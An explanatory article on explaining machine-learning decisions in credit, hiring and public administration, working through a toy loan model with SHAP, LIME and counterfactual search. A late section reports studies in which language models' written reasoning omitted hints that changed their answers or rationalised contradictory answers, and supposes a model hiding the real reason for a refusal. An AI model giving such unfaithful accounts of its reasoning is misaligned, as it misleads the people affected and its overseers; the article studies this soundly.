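# Technical Explanations of Machine-Learning Models in Law and Policy

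## How a model reaches a decision about a person

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to past data, that turns facts about a new case into a prediction or score. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, employers use them to sort job applicants, and public bodies use them in pretrial detention, child welfare and tax auditing. Courts, regulators and legislatures increasingly require institutions to explain the decisions they make with a model. Computer scientists have built methods for explaining what a model computes, but these methods may not give a judge, a regulator or a refused applicant the explanation they want.

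### From past records to a score

A developer builds a model from training data, which are records of past cases with known outcomes. For a lender, these are records of old loans. Each record holds facts about the borrower, such as income or debt, and each fact the model uses is called a feature. The record also shows what happened afterwards. From this the developer picks one measurable quantity for the model to predict, called the target variable. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

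The target variable stands in for something the institution cares about but often cannot measure. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of police forces that would like to predict crime but have data on arrests instead. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and officers choose whom to arrest. Repayment is easier for a lender to measure, but someone still has to decide whether a borrower who paid three months late counts as having repaid.

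In older kinds of automation, an agency might have programmers turn its written eligibility rules into software, in which case people still set the rules. Or it might train a model to imitate earlier human judgements, as when software learns to grade essays from teachers' marks. When a model predicts an outcome, the rule comes from the data. Barocas and colleagues note that staff in a traditional admissions office argue over how much each criterion should count. Once the office decides to admit the applicants with the highest predicted college grades, the fitting procedure sets the weights, and staff are left to argue largely about which outcome to predict.

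For a new applicant, the model returns a score, often an estimated probability. The institution then decides what consequence the score has, usually by setting a threshold that separates a yes from a no. It may also weigh the score along with other information or let an employee overrule the result.

### A loan model with three features

Take a fictional lender that records three yes-or-no features about each applicant: A, a steady income; B, low debt; and C, long residence at one address. Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender's model estimates the probability of repayment as

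0.40 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.10C + 0.10AB

and the lender grants a loan at 0.65 or above. The last term is an interaction. A times B equals 1 only for somebody with both a steady income and low debt, so low debt adds 0.10 to the score of a person without a steady income and 0.20 to the score of a person who has one. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of applicant, and a short table can hold the whole model.

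| Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Long residence (C) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.40 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 0.50 | refuse (Ben) |
| no | yes | no | 0.50 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0.60 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 0.60 | refuse (Ana) |
| yes | no | yes | 0.70 | grant |
| yes | yes | no | 0.80 | grant |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.90 | grant |

Ana has a steady income, high debt and a short time at her address, and scores 0.60. Ben has lived at one address for years but has neither a steady income nor low debt, and scores 0.50. The lender refuses both. The table also shows that nobody without a steady income can get a loan, since such an applicant can score at most 0.60. Neither Ana nor Ben could learn this from a single score.

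Ana's 0.60 means the model estimates that about sixty in a hundred borrowers with the same three answers repay. The model has no other information about her. Barocas and colleagues give the similar example of a car insurer that charges the owner of a red sports car more because such cars have more accidents. The owner may be an excellent driver, but the insurer has no data on that. The lender is rejecting a group of borrowers even though it estimates that most of them would repay. It may have good reason to if a default costs far more than a repaid loan earns, but the formula doesn't include that reason. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would get Ana the loan without changing the model.

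Real models usually have far more features and interactions than the toy model. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion kinds of applicant, and 250 features contain 31,125 possible pairs like AB. Some systems in use are nevertheless close to the toy model. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, it uses 12 criteria, while the old score used about 250 data points. SCHUFA says that each criterion earns points, that anyone can add them up, and that the total lies between 100 and 999. One criterion, the time a person has lived at their current address, is a graded version of feature C. A person earns nothing for the first seven months, 63 points in the tenth year and the maximum of 94 after twenty years. SCHUFA's stated reason, in *Age of the current address*, is that people who moved recently have a higher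 statistical risk of payment difficulties.

Many German credit decisions still don't use the published formula. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25 percent of companies had switched from its older industry scores to the new one, and about half of all customers were due to use it by the end of 2026. Banks also combine the score with their own data.

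Large language models are at the far end of the range. They take in text and may return a recommendation or a finished decision in prose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) counts them among algorithmic decision systems, along with agents that carry out a sequence of decisions on an operator's behalf. Such a system may not have a short list of features or a visible threshold, but it can write reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) examines whether it is lawful and moral for generative AI to make justifications so easy for referees in Nevada, and for legal decision-makers generally.

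### From officials to software

Institutions had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used models. Barocas and colleagues argue that when a model takes over the work of a bureaucracy, the obligations that went with that work still apply. They are replying to a common defence of machine learning, that models deserve no special suspicion because human beings are black boxes too. This defence compares models with individuals acting alone, but bureaucracies usually make the decisions on credit, hiring and admissions, under formal rules and with opportunities for challenge and correction. Barocas and colleagues also quote Strandburg's point in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) that institutions ask officials for reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to error, not because anyone expects an accurate report of their thought processes.

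Explaining a decision takes effort, so people don't ask for reasons every time. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, sets out three conditions under which people think a decision-maker owes an explanation. The decision must affect someone else, learning that it was wrong must be of some use, and there must be some reason to suspect an error. American law broadly follows this pattern, with exceptions. A manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone is liable whatever its reasons were, and states that once made couples prove a wrong before divorcing no longer do so. Ana's case meets the first two conditions, since the refusal affects her and the lender can reverse it. The third is harder to meet, because someone who has seen only the word "refused" has little basis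 for suspecting an error. The paper concludes that AI systems should, for the time being, meet the same standard of explanation as people.

The French *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) already gave every person a right "to know and to dispute the data and logic" of automatic processing when its results are used against them. The European Union's data protection law and American credit law now impose their own duties. Colorado's latest statute on consequential decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

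When a formula replaces a loan officer, a lawyer can no longer cross-examine the decision-maker, but anyone with access to the formula can change one input and run it again. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, which permits an exact test of a kind that human judgement rarely allows.

### Four things to explain

When Ana asks the lender to explain, she may want to know why she in particular got 0.60 and was refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had this request in mind. They consider an explanation of a decision useful if it answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. Ana might ask the third question about a neighbour with the same income and debts who got a loan. The neighbour's long residence accounts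 for the difference.

She could also ask how the model works for all applicants. The answer is in the formula and the table, not in Ana's own score, and it includes the fact that no one without a steady income can succeed. A regulator will often care more about the general rule than about any one applicant.

Someone at the lender chose to predict repayment rather than, say, profit, to record length of residence, to rely on a particular set of old loans and to set the cutoff at 0.65. The table doesn't show the reasons for these design choices. Strandburg argues that the debate has concentrated on explanations to the person affected and has neglected explanations of such choices. In large systems, some people set the goals, others turn the goals into criteria, and still others apply the criteria to cases. Each group needs explanations from the others to do its job. Strandburg compares turning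 goals into criteria to rulemaking, the process by which an American agency adopts general rules and has to give public reasons for them. In government, this task can be close to actual rulemaking. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes design choices in agency software that determine outcomes across many cases without the public notice and comment that administrative law requires.

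The institution must also decide whether to use a model at all. Barocas and colleagues treat this as a question of legitimacy and think it should come before questions about fair treatment between groups, because a model that treats groups fairly can still serve a purpose it should not serve. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) studied eight cases of decision-making by prediction, and one recurring shortcoming they list is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. The lender's model, for example, estimates whether Ana would repay the standard loan, but not whether she would repay a smaller one or the same one over a longer term, either of which might suit both sides better than a refusal. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens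 to people, so any assessment of harm has to examine the organisation that deploys it. The claim is broad, but the loan case makes it plausible, since a lender that reviews every refusal by hand and a lender that reviews none could use the same formula with very different results for Ana.

### Three sources of opacity

All four requests can fail because the applicant cannot see into the system. In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this: secrecy, technical illiteracy and the complexity of the models themselves. Each calls for a different remedy.

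Institutions choose whether to keep their decision processes secret. New York City assigns pupils to schools partly by lottery numbers and does not disclose the process to parents. Officials defend this by citing trade secrets and the fear that parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg think such defences succeed less often than institutions suggest. Disclosure invites gaming only if the features are loose stand-ins for what the institution wants to know, people can change them, doing so takes little money or effort, and the change improves the score without improving the person's real eligibility. Few of the loan model's features meet all these conditions. Nobody can produce a long residence on demand, and an applicant who finds steady work has become a better risk. Ana could perhaps game the model by moving some debt into a relative's name for a month. The main justification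 for trade secrets is that they let a developer recover its investment, which does not apply when a public body builds its own system with public money. The article analyses incentives and does not measure how often claims of secrecy are pretexts, but a court could use its conditions to question a lender that makes such a claim.

A lender could publish the formula and many applicants would still not understand it, because reading it takes some algebra. SCHUFA chose points instead of percentages to make its score clearer, and calculating the score takes only addition. Even so, vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, reports cases of people whose rating fell from "very good" or "excellent" to "good" or lower although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. One of them told the Bavarian consumer centre in March 2026 that the drop was neither transparent nor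 justified. People who complain are not a representative sample of the public, and arithmetic may be the smaller part of their difficulty, because adding up the points correctly does not show them why a new formula should give the same history a lower score.

A model's complexity can make it hard to understand even when the institution hides nothing and the reader is an expert. Strandburg adopts the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas's definition of an inscrutable model as one whose rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". This makes it hard to tell whether the model will behave sensibly in an unusual case. It also makes it hard for data scientists and subject specialists, such as credit officers, to check each other's work. A developer can still describe the model's objective, training data and type, and Cofone and Strandburg add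 that the developer chose how complex to make it. Such a description doesn't explain how one person's features led to that person's score, and most technical explanation methods try to provide that explanation.

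## What the main explanation methods compute

The best-known methods for explaining a single score are SHAP and LIME, which rate each feature's contribution, and counterfactual search, which looks for a change that would reverse the decision. All three produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate program computes after the developer has finished the model. The program feeds made-up applicants into the model and works from their scores, so it doesn't need to read the model's formula. A lender can run the same program on a formula with three features or on a neural network with millions of internal numbers. A trained person can read an interpretable model without such a program, which is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models in important decisions.

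### Dividing a score among the features

In the loan model, long residence adds 0.10 to any applicant's score, so its contribution is easy to identify. The separate contributions of income and debt are harder to identify because the formula doesn't specify how much of the 0.10 from their interaction belongs to each.

SHAP divides the difference between a person's score and a reference applicant's score among the features. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, with features in place of players. The calculation starts from the reference applicant and switches the features, one at a time, to the values of the person whose score needs explaining. The resulting change in the score can depend on which features have already been switched, so SHAP averages each feature's change over every possible order.

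Suppose the reference applicant has a steady income, low debt and long residence, and so scores 0.90. Ben scores 0.50, which is 0.40 less. His residence matches the reference applicant's, so it contributes nothing in any order. That leaves two orders to compare, income before debt and debt before income.

| Order of switching | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.90 to 0.60, a loss of 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.50, a loss of 0.10 |
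| Debt first | 0.70 to 0.50, a loss of 0.20 | 0.90 to 0.70, a loss of 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Ben's shortfall therefore divides into 0.25 for income and 0.15 for debt. For a model with n features, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values, so the second bracket is the effect of switching i after the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i. For Ben's income, half the total weight goes to groups without debt and half to groups with debt, which gives the average in the table.

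Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and gave a mathematical argument for the Shapley rule. They showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley rule meets all three of the following requirements. First, the numbers must sum to the model's score, as they do for Ben (0.90 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.50). Second, a feature that is absent from the input must get zero. Third, if a developer changes the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that feature's number must not fall.

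The proof takes v(S) as given, but v(S) depends on the reference applicant. Compared with the reference applicant used for Ben, Ana scores 0.30 lower, with 0.20 of the gap attributed to debt and 0.10 to residence. The order of the features doesn't affect these amounts because her income is the same as the reference applicant's. If the reference applicant instead has none of the three advantages and scores 0.40, Ana scores 0.20 higher, and her only attribution is +0.20 for income. Her debt and short residence receive no attribution because the reference applicant has them too. Both calculations are exact and describe the same refusal by the same model.

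SHAP programs usually compare a person with many past applicants and average the results. If the lender's files held equal numbers of all eight kinds of applicant, the average score would be 0.625, and Ana would get about +0.11 for income, −0.09 for debt and −0.05 for residence. The programs normally list features by the size of their contribution, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. An explanation of Ana's refusal would therefore list her steady income first, even though it counted in her favour.

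A lender explaining a refusal has more reason to compare the applicant with people it accepted, but it must still choose which ones. Compared with an accepted applicant who has a steady income, high debt and long residence, Ana falls short by 0.10, all of it from residence. Compared with one who has a steady income, low debt and short residence, she falls short by 0.20, all of it from debt. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) derives reasons for credit refusals by comparing refused applicants with real applicants whose scores lie in a passing band, and acknowledges that the Shapley rule does not determine the choice of reference applicants. Its method also groups related features into blocks, so a block for revolving credit may be the main reason for a refusal without showing whether the applicant's balance was too high or the credit limit too low.

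Programs also differ in how they fill in the features that have not yet switched. Some draw the missing values from all past applicants, and others only from applicants who resemble the person on the features already switched. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only if the features are statistically independent. Suppose the lender also recorded home ownership, the formula did not use it, and people with steady incomes were more likely to own a home. Home ownership would get an attribution of zero if the program drew from all applicants, but some credit if it drew from similar ones, because knowing that an applicant owns a home raises the score one should expect. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as drawing from similar applicants, but then assume independence to make the calculation manageable, which amounts to drawing from all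 applicants. Mixing one person's values with another's in this way can produce a twenty-year-old with thirty years at the same address, and the model's score for such a person may mean little.

Three features require only eight scores, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number, so most SHAP programs calculate a sample of the scores and estimate the rest.

### Fitting a simple formula around one person

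LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed, approximates the model with a simpler one, called a local surrogate, that only has to be accurate for people similar to the applicant. The program makes several thousand random variations of the applicant and gets the model's score for each. It gives more weight to the variations that resemble the applicant most. Then it fits a linear formula g to the scores by minimising

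Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

where f(z) is the model's score for variation z and π(z) is its weight. To keep the explanation short, the user sets a maximum number of features for g. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The weight shrinks with distance from the applicant, and the developer decides how fast. Eight kinds of applicant are few enough to show the effect of this choice without sampling. Suppose the weights cover only Ana and the three kinds of applicant who differ from her in one answer. The surrogate then has coefficients of 0.20 for steady income, 0.20 for low debt and 0.10 for long residence. If all eight kinds count equally, the coefficients become 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and they are the same for Ben as for Ana. Widening the weights therefore changes Ana's explanation from a tie between income and debt to a clear lead for income.

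A LIME coefficient is a slope that estimates how much the score would move if the feature changed, whereas a Shapley attribution is a share of a difference that has already occurred. LIME's coefficients also don't have to reproduce the person's score. With equal weights, the surrogate gives Ana 0.625 instead of 0.60. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, because such weights generally violate at least one of their three properties.

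The method assumes that a straight-line formula can describe the model near the person being scored. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail if the model's scores curve sharply even close to that person, in which case no faithful linear explanation exists. The program can still measure how poorly the formula fits the sampled scores and report that to the user.

Even an approximate surrogate can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right 94 percent of the time on posts it hadn't seen. For one post, the surrogate gave large coefficients to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The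 classifier's accuracy did not reveal that it depended on this accident of the data.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a different input that would have produced a different result, rather than dividing up the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of telling an applicant that the lender refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted an explanation that a person could act on without understanding the model.

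Finding one is a search problem. The program keeps the model fixed and looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, y′ is the score they would need, and d measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ step by step until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several, because the smallest change may not be the most useful to know.

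They tested three versions of d on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For each student, the program looked for the changes that would give an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. When d was the ordinary squared distance, the program returned a grade average of 8.4, about twice what is normally possible, and an LSAT score of 20.6. Grade averages cover a much smaller range of numbers than LSAT scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as a short distance. The program also assigned fractional and negative values to race until the researchers restricted it to its two codes.

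Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the absolute change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which reflects how much it typically varies between people, and then adding up the results. Under this measure, the same student keeps the 2.7 average and needs an LSAT score of 34.9. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter. The recommended measure would not work on the loan model, though, because the median absolute deviation is zero whenever more than half of the applicants give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and the program cannot divide by zero.

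For the loan model, counting how many answers change is simpler. Ana has two counterfactuals with a single change. Low debt would raise her score to 0.80, and long residence would raise it to 0.70. Either would get her the loan, so a program that reports only one needs some way to choose between them. Ben has only one, a steady income, which would raise his score to 0.70. Low debt alone would leave his score at 0.60, and he would still be refused, even though the Shapley calculation attributed 0.15 of his shortfall to debt.

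The search for a counterfactual treats each feature as if it could change while the others stayed the same, but a person who earns more may also have changed jobs or moved house. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and one wrong entry does not usually make the others wrong. They also think it unrealistic to require a company to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public.

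### Six explanations of one refusal

The table below collects the results for Ana.

| Method and comparison | Steady income | Debt | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, against an applicant with all three advantages | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Shapley, against an applicant with none | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, against the average of all eight kinds | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| LIME, nearest applicants only (slopes) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
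| LIME, all applicants equally (slopes) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual search, one change | already yes | low debt is enough | long residence is enough |

All the rows are correct. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson 2022) describes methods of this kind as explaining why a model gave one output rather than another, and the rows differ partly because the methods make different comparisons. Shapley attribution accounts for the gap between Ana's score and a reference applicant's. LIME estimates how sensitive the score is to each feature among applicants similar to her, and counterfactual search finds a change that would have been enough for approval. If Ana asks why she was refused, somebody has to choose one of these comparisons and then a reference applicant, a neighbourhood or a distance measure. If the lender makes these choices, it can select the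 explanation it prefers to give.

### How often explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave conflicts between explanation methods their usual name. The paper reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 22 of whom said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction. Of the 25, 21 had often seen the results conflict, by which they meant different top features, a different order of features, or opposite signs. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. Almost all of them saw no point in comparing the numbers themselves, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

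The researchers then compared LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four methods that use a model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Two of their four datasets contained records about people, one contained news articles and one contained images. For a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each, and still more on the news articles.

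LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, where both rated the same patches of each picture, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. On the defendant data, some pairs of gradient methods consistently agreed and others consistently conflicted. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the methods calculate different things, as in Ana's table, and that a conflict need not mean either method has failed. Conflicts are still a problem for anyone who has to act on the result. When the researchers showed users of these methods pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 percent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding.

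Later studies found that explanations can change even when the method stays the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times on the same trained model and the same people, with a new random sample of 100 reference records each time. On a credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers, using a neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, German Credit and a set of diabetes records, the most common top feature ranked first in 96 to 97 percent of runs. Explanations could differ even when the model was confident, as in one German Credit refusal where two runs shared none of their top three features.

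Using more reference records should make the explanations more consistent, but it takes more computing time. A single set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Replacing the random records with a few cluster averages made the runs much more consistent, but it also changed what the borrowers were compared with. Between 78 and 90 percent of the borrowers' top-three lists then differed from those based on the full data by more than the study's benchmark for random variation. A lender using cluster averages could therefore get the same reasons every time, but those reasons would depend on how it summarised the data. The 42.9 percent figure shows that a lender should rerun the calculation before treating the first item on the list as the reason for a refusal, but it comes from one kind of model on one dataset and isn't a general error rate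 for SHAP.

The way a developer records a feature can also change the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income model fixed and replaced exact ages with twelve age bands. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, while the prediction stayed the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how typical this is, using a different model and census dataset. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people with exact ages and with six kinds of age band, and repeated each calculation to measure how much the result varied by chance. KernelSHAP's attribution to age shifted by more than chance in all six cases, and LIME's in only two. LIME had fewer such shifts mainly because its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats.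 The order of the twelve features hardly changed under either method. Large reversals are possible, but Patel's results give no reason to think that age bands usually cause them.

### Different models that make the same decisions

Two models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose the lender had used this formula instead, with the same threshold of 0.65:

0.30 + 0.30A + 0.10B + 0.20C

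It accepts and refuses the same kinds of applicant as the original. Ana still scores 0.60, Ben 0.50 and the applicant with all three advantages 0.90. But Ana's shortfall of 0.30 now divides into 0.10 for debt and 0.20 for residence, which reverses the order of her reasons.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often two models that make the same prediction get different SHAP explanations. The study trained several types of model on 24 datasets and made 93,510 comparisons between such pairs. In 35.4 percent of these comparisons, the two SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed for models of the same type, but often disagreed when one model was based on decision trees and the other was linear. A linear formula has no interaction terms like AB, so it must spread their effect over the separate features. The percentage depends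 on the 0.5 cutoff, which is a convention.

If two models use debt differently, accurate explanations of them should differ too, so this kind of disagreement is not a fault in SHAP. But it limits what an applicant like Ana can learn, because her reasons depend partly on which type of model the lender chose. The effect may be smaller for the most important features. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest features kept roughly the same rank across models, while the ranks of those in the middle changed more. On that evidence, the first reason in a refusal letter would be more dependable than the third or fourth.

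### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does. A stable explanation may still be unfaithful, since a program could give the same wrong answer every time. Anyone can check the explanations of Ana's score against the formula, but a complex model has no known true attributions to check against. Some evaluators instead check whether methods agree with each other or whether an expert finds the result plausible. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) calls this circular, because it rewards agreement whether or not the methods are right. It tests methods on artificial data for which the correct attributions are known.

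Other tests change the input and measure how the score changes. Two of them start from a short list of features that an explanation has identified as important. The sufficiency test keeps only those features, while the comprehensiveness test removes only those features. If the list is good, most of the score should remain in the first test, and the score should fall sharply in the second.

These tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose long residence adds 0.15 instead of 0.10 in the loan formula, so that an applicant with all three advantages scores 0.95. One explanation names residence as the most important feature apart from income, and another names low debt. Removing a feature means setting it to "no". Keeping only residence gives a score of 0.55, while keeping only low debt gives 0.50, so the sufficiency test favours the first explanation. Removing residence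 lowers the score by 0.15, while removing low debt lowers it by 0.20, so the comprehensiveness test favours the second. The results differ because of the interaction term, which makes low debt add more to the score when the applicant also has a steady income.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests can disagree with each other, and with a third, about which of two explanations is more faithful. The third test checks how well the attributions predict the change in score when the inputs change. The researchers argue that the word "faithfulness" leaves open choices such as which comparisons matter and how to combine them, and that whoever runs the test should justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation. This seems right for Ana. If she wants to know what to change, the effect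 of changing one feature from her actual position matters more than the score of an imaginary person who has only that feature. A general rating of a method's faithfulness can't settle such a choice. This includes the one-to-five scores that Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) assigned by their own judgement in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*.

Watson raises the more basic question of whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the world. He discusses a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would describe the model correctly but badly mislead a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma.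 Watson also complains that most methods don't estimate how often they are wrong. An applicant who receives a list of reasons usually can't tell whether a second run would have produced the same list.

### Explanations that language models write

A large language model generates reasons for its own answer in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reasons describe what produced the answer. Researchers can test whether they do by changing something in the prompt that affects the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

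In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of a faithful one.

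*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, another 2025 study, used no planted hints, which are artificial. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. A model that answers yes to both questions, or no to both, has contradicted itself, and at least one of its arguments must be a rationalisation. The researchers found systematic contradictions in 13 percent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, 7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

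Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus did very well on one test and poorly on the other. The swapped questions detect only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, and a model can be consistent while leaving out something that influenced it. The omission is the greater worry for a refused applicant. If a language model turned Ana down because of her address and wrote a sensible paragraph about her debts, nothing in the paragraph would reveal the real reason. The lender could check by changing the address in her file and running the application again, many times if the answers vary. The companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the same test works on any model that a lender can query.

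## Causes, reasons and justifications

Even if the lender calculated Ana's score correctly and explained it accurately, she could still think the refusal was wrong. When she asks "Why was I refused?", she may want to know what caused the refusal, what reasons the lender acted on, or what makes the refusal lawful or right.

### Three meanings of "why"

A cause is something that produced the output. Ana's high debt was a cause of her refusal, because with low debt she would have scored 0.80 and received the loan. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search all look for causes of this kind, which are causes only inside the model. High debt lowers Ana's score whether or not it makes her less likely to repay.

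A reason, as used here, is a consideration that a decision-maker acted on. The formula has no aims, so the reasons for Ana's refusal are those of people. The lender turns down applicants who score below 0.65 because it wants to limit its losses, and perhaps a credit officer let her score stand because nothing in the file looked unusual. Some causes are not reasons. If a clerk had mistyped Ana's debts, the error would have caused the refusal, but nobody at the lender would have considered it a reason to refuse her.

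A justification is whatever makes the decision lawful or right, even if the decision-maker didn't have it in mind. If Ana had forged her payslips and nobody had noticed, the lender would have had good grounds for refusing her but wouldn't have acted on them. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) takes this distinction from the philosophy of action, which separates motivating reasons from normative ones. In the paper's example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the donation service will test for it. This reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

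"Your debt lowered the score" is a true statement about a cause, but it doesn't settle whether a lender may count debt at all, or so heavily. High debt lowers Ana's score by 0.20 because she has a steady income, but lowers Ben's by only 0.10 because he has none. If Ana asks why the same debts should count twice as much against her, a feature attribution shows only that they do. To answer her, the lender would need evidence that debt matters more among people with steady incomes, and a rule that permits it to use that evidence. It would also have to defend the cutoff of 0.65, which is the break-even point for a lender that loses 65 on each default and earns 35 on each repaid loan. Those figures would give the lender a commercial justification, though Ana might reply that commercial grounds aren't enough.

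*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses why people want models explained. Some see an explanation as a form of respect owed to the person, some want it to help people change their results, and some want a basis for judging whether the decision was justified. Knowing the causes may be enough to help someone change a result, but judging whether the decision was justified also requires a standard. Selbst and Barocas warn that people often rely on intuition for this judgment and accept a feature because its connection with the outcome seems sensible.

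### Explanations as a "bait and switch"

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that post-hoc explanations are presented as reasons but often fail to guide action, reveal the actual grounds of a decision, or support judgements of blame. They mainly criticise methods like LIME.

One example is an invented law school that admits students by college grade average and LSAT score. On made-up records of 150 applicants, a straight-line rule misclassifies nine people and a small neural network misclassifies six, so the school prefers the network. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. To explain it, the school draws a straight line that nearly matches the curve around an LSAT score of 165 but is far from it at 175. An applicant with a 175 who relied on the line would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network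 requires at least 3.4.

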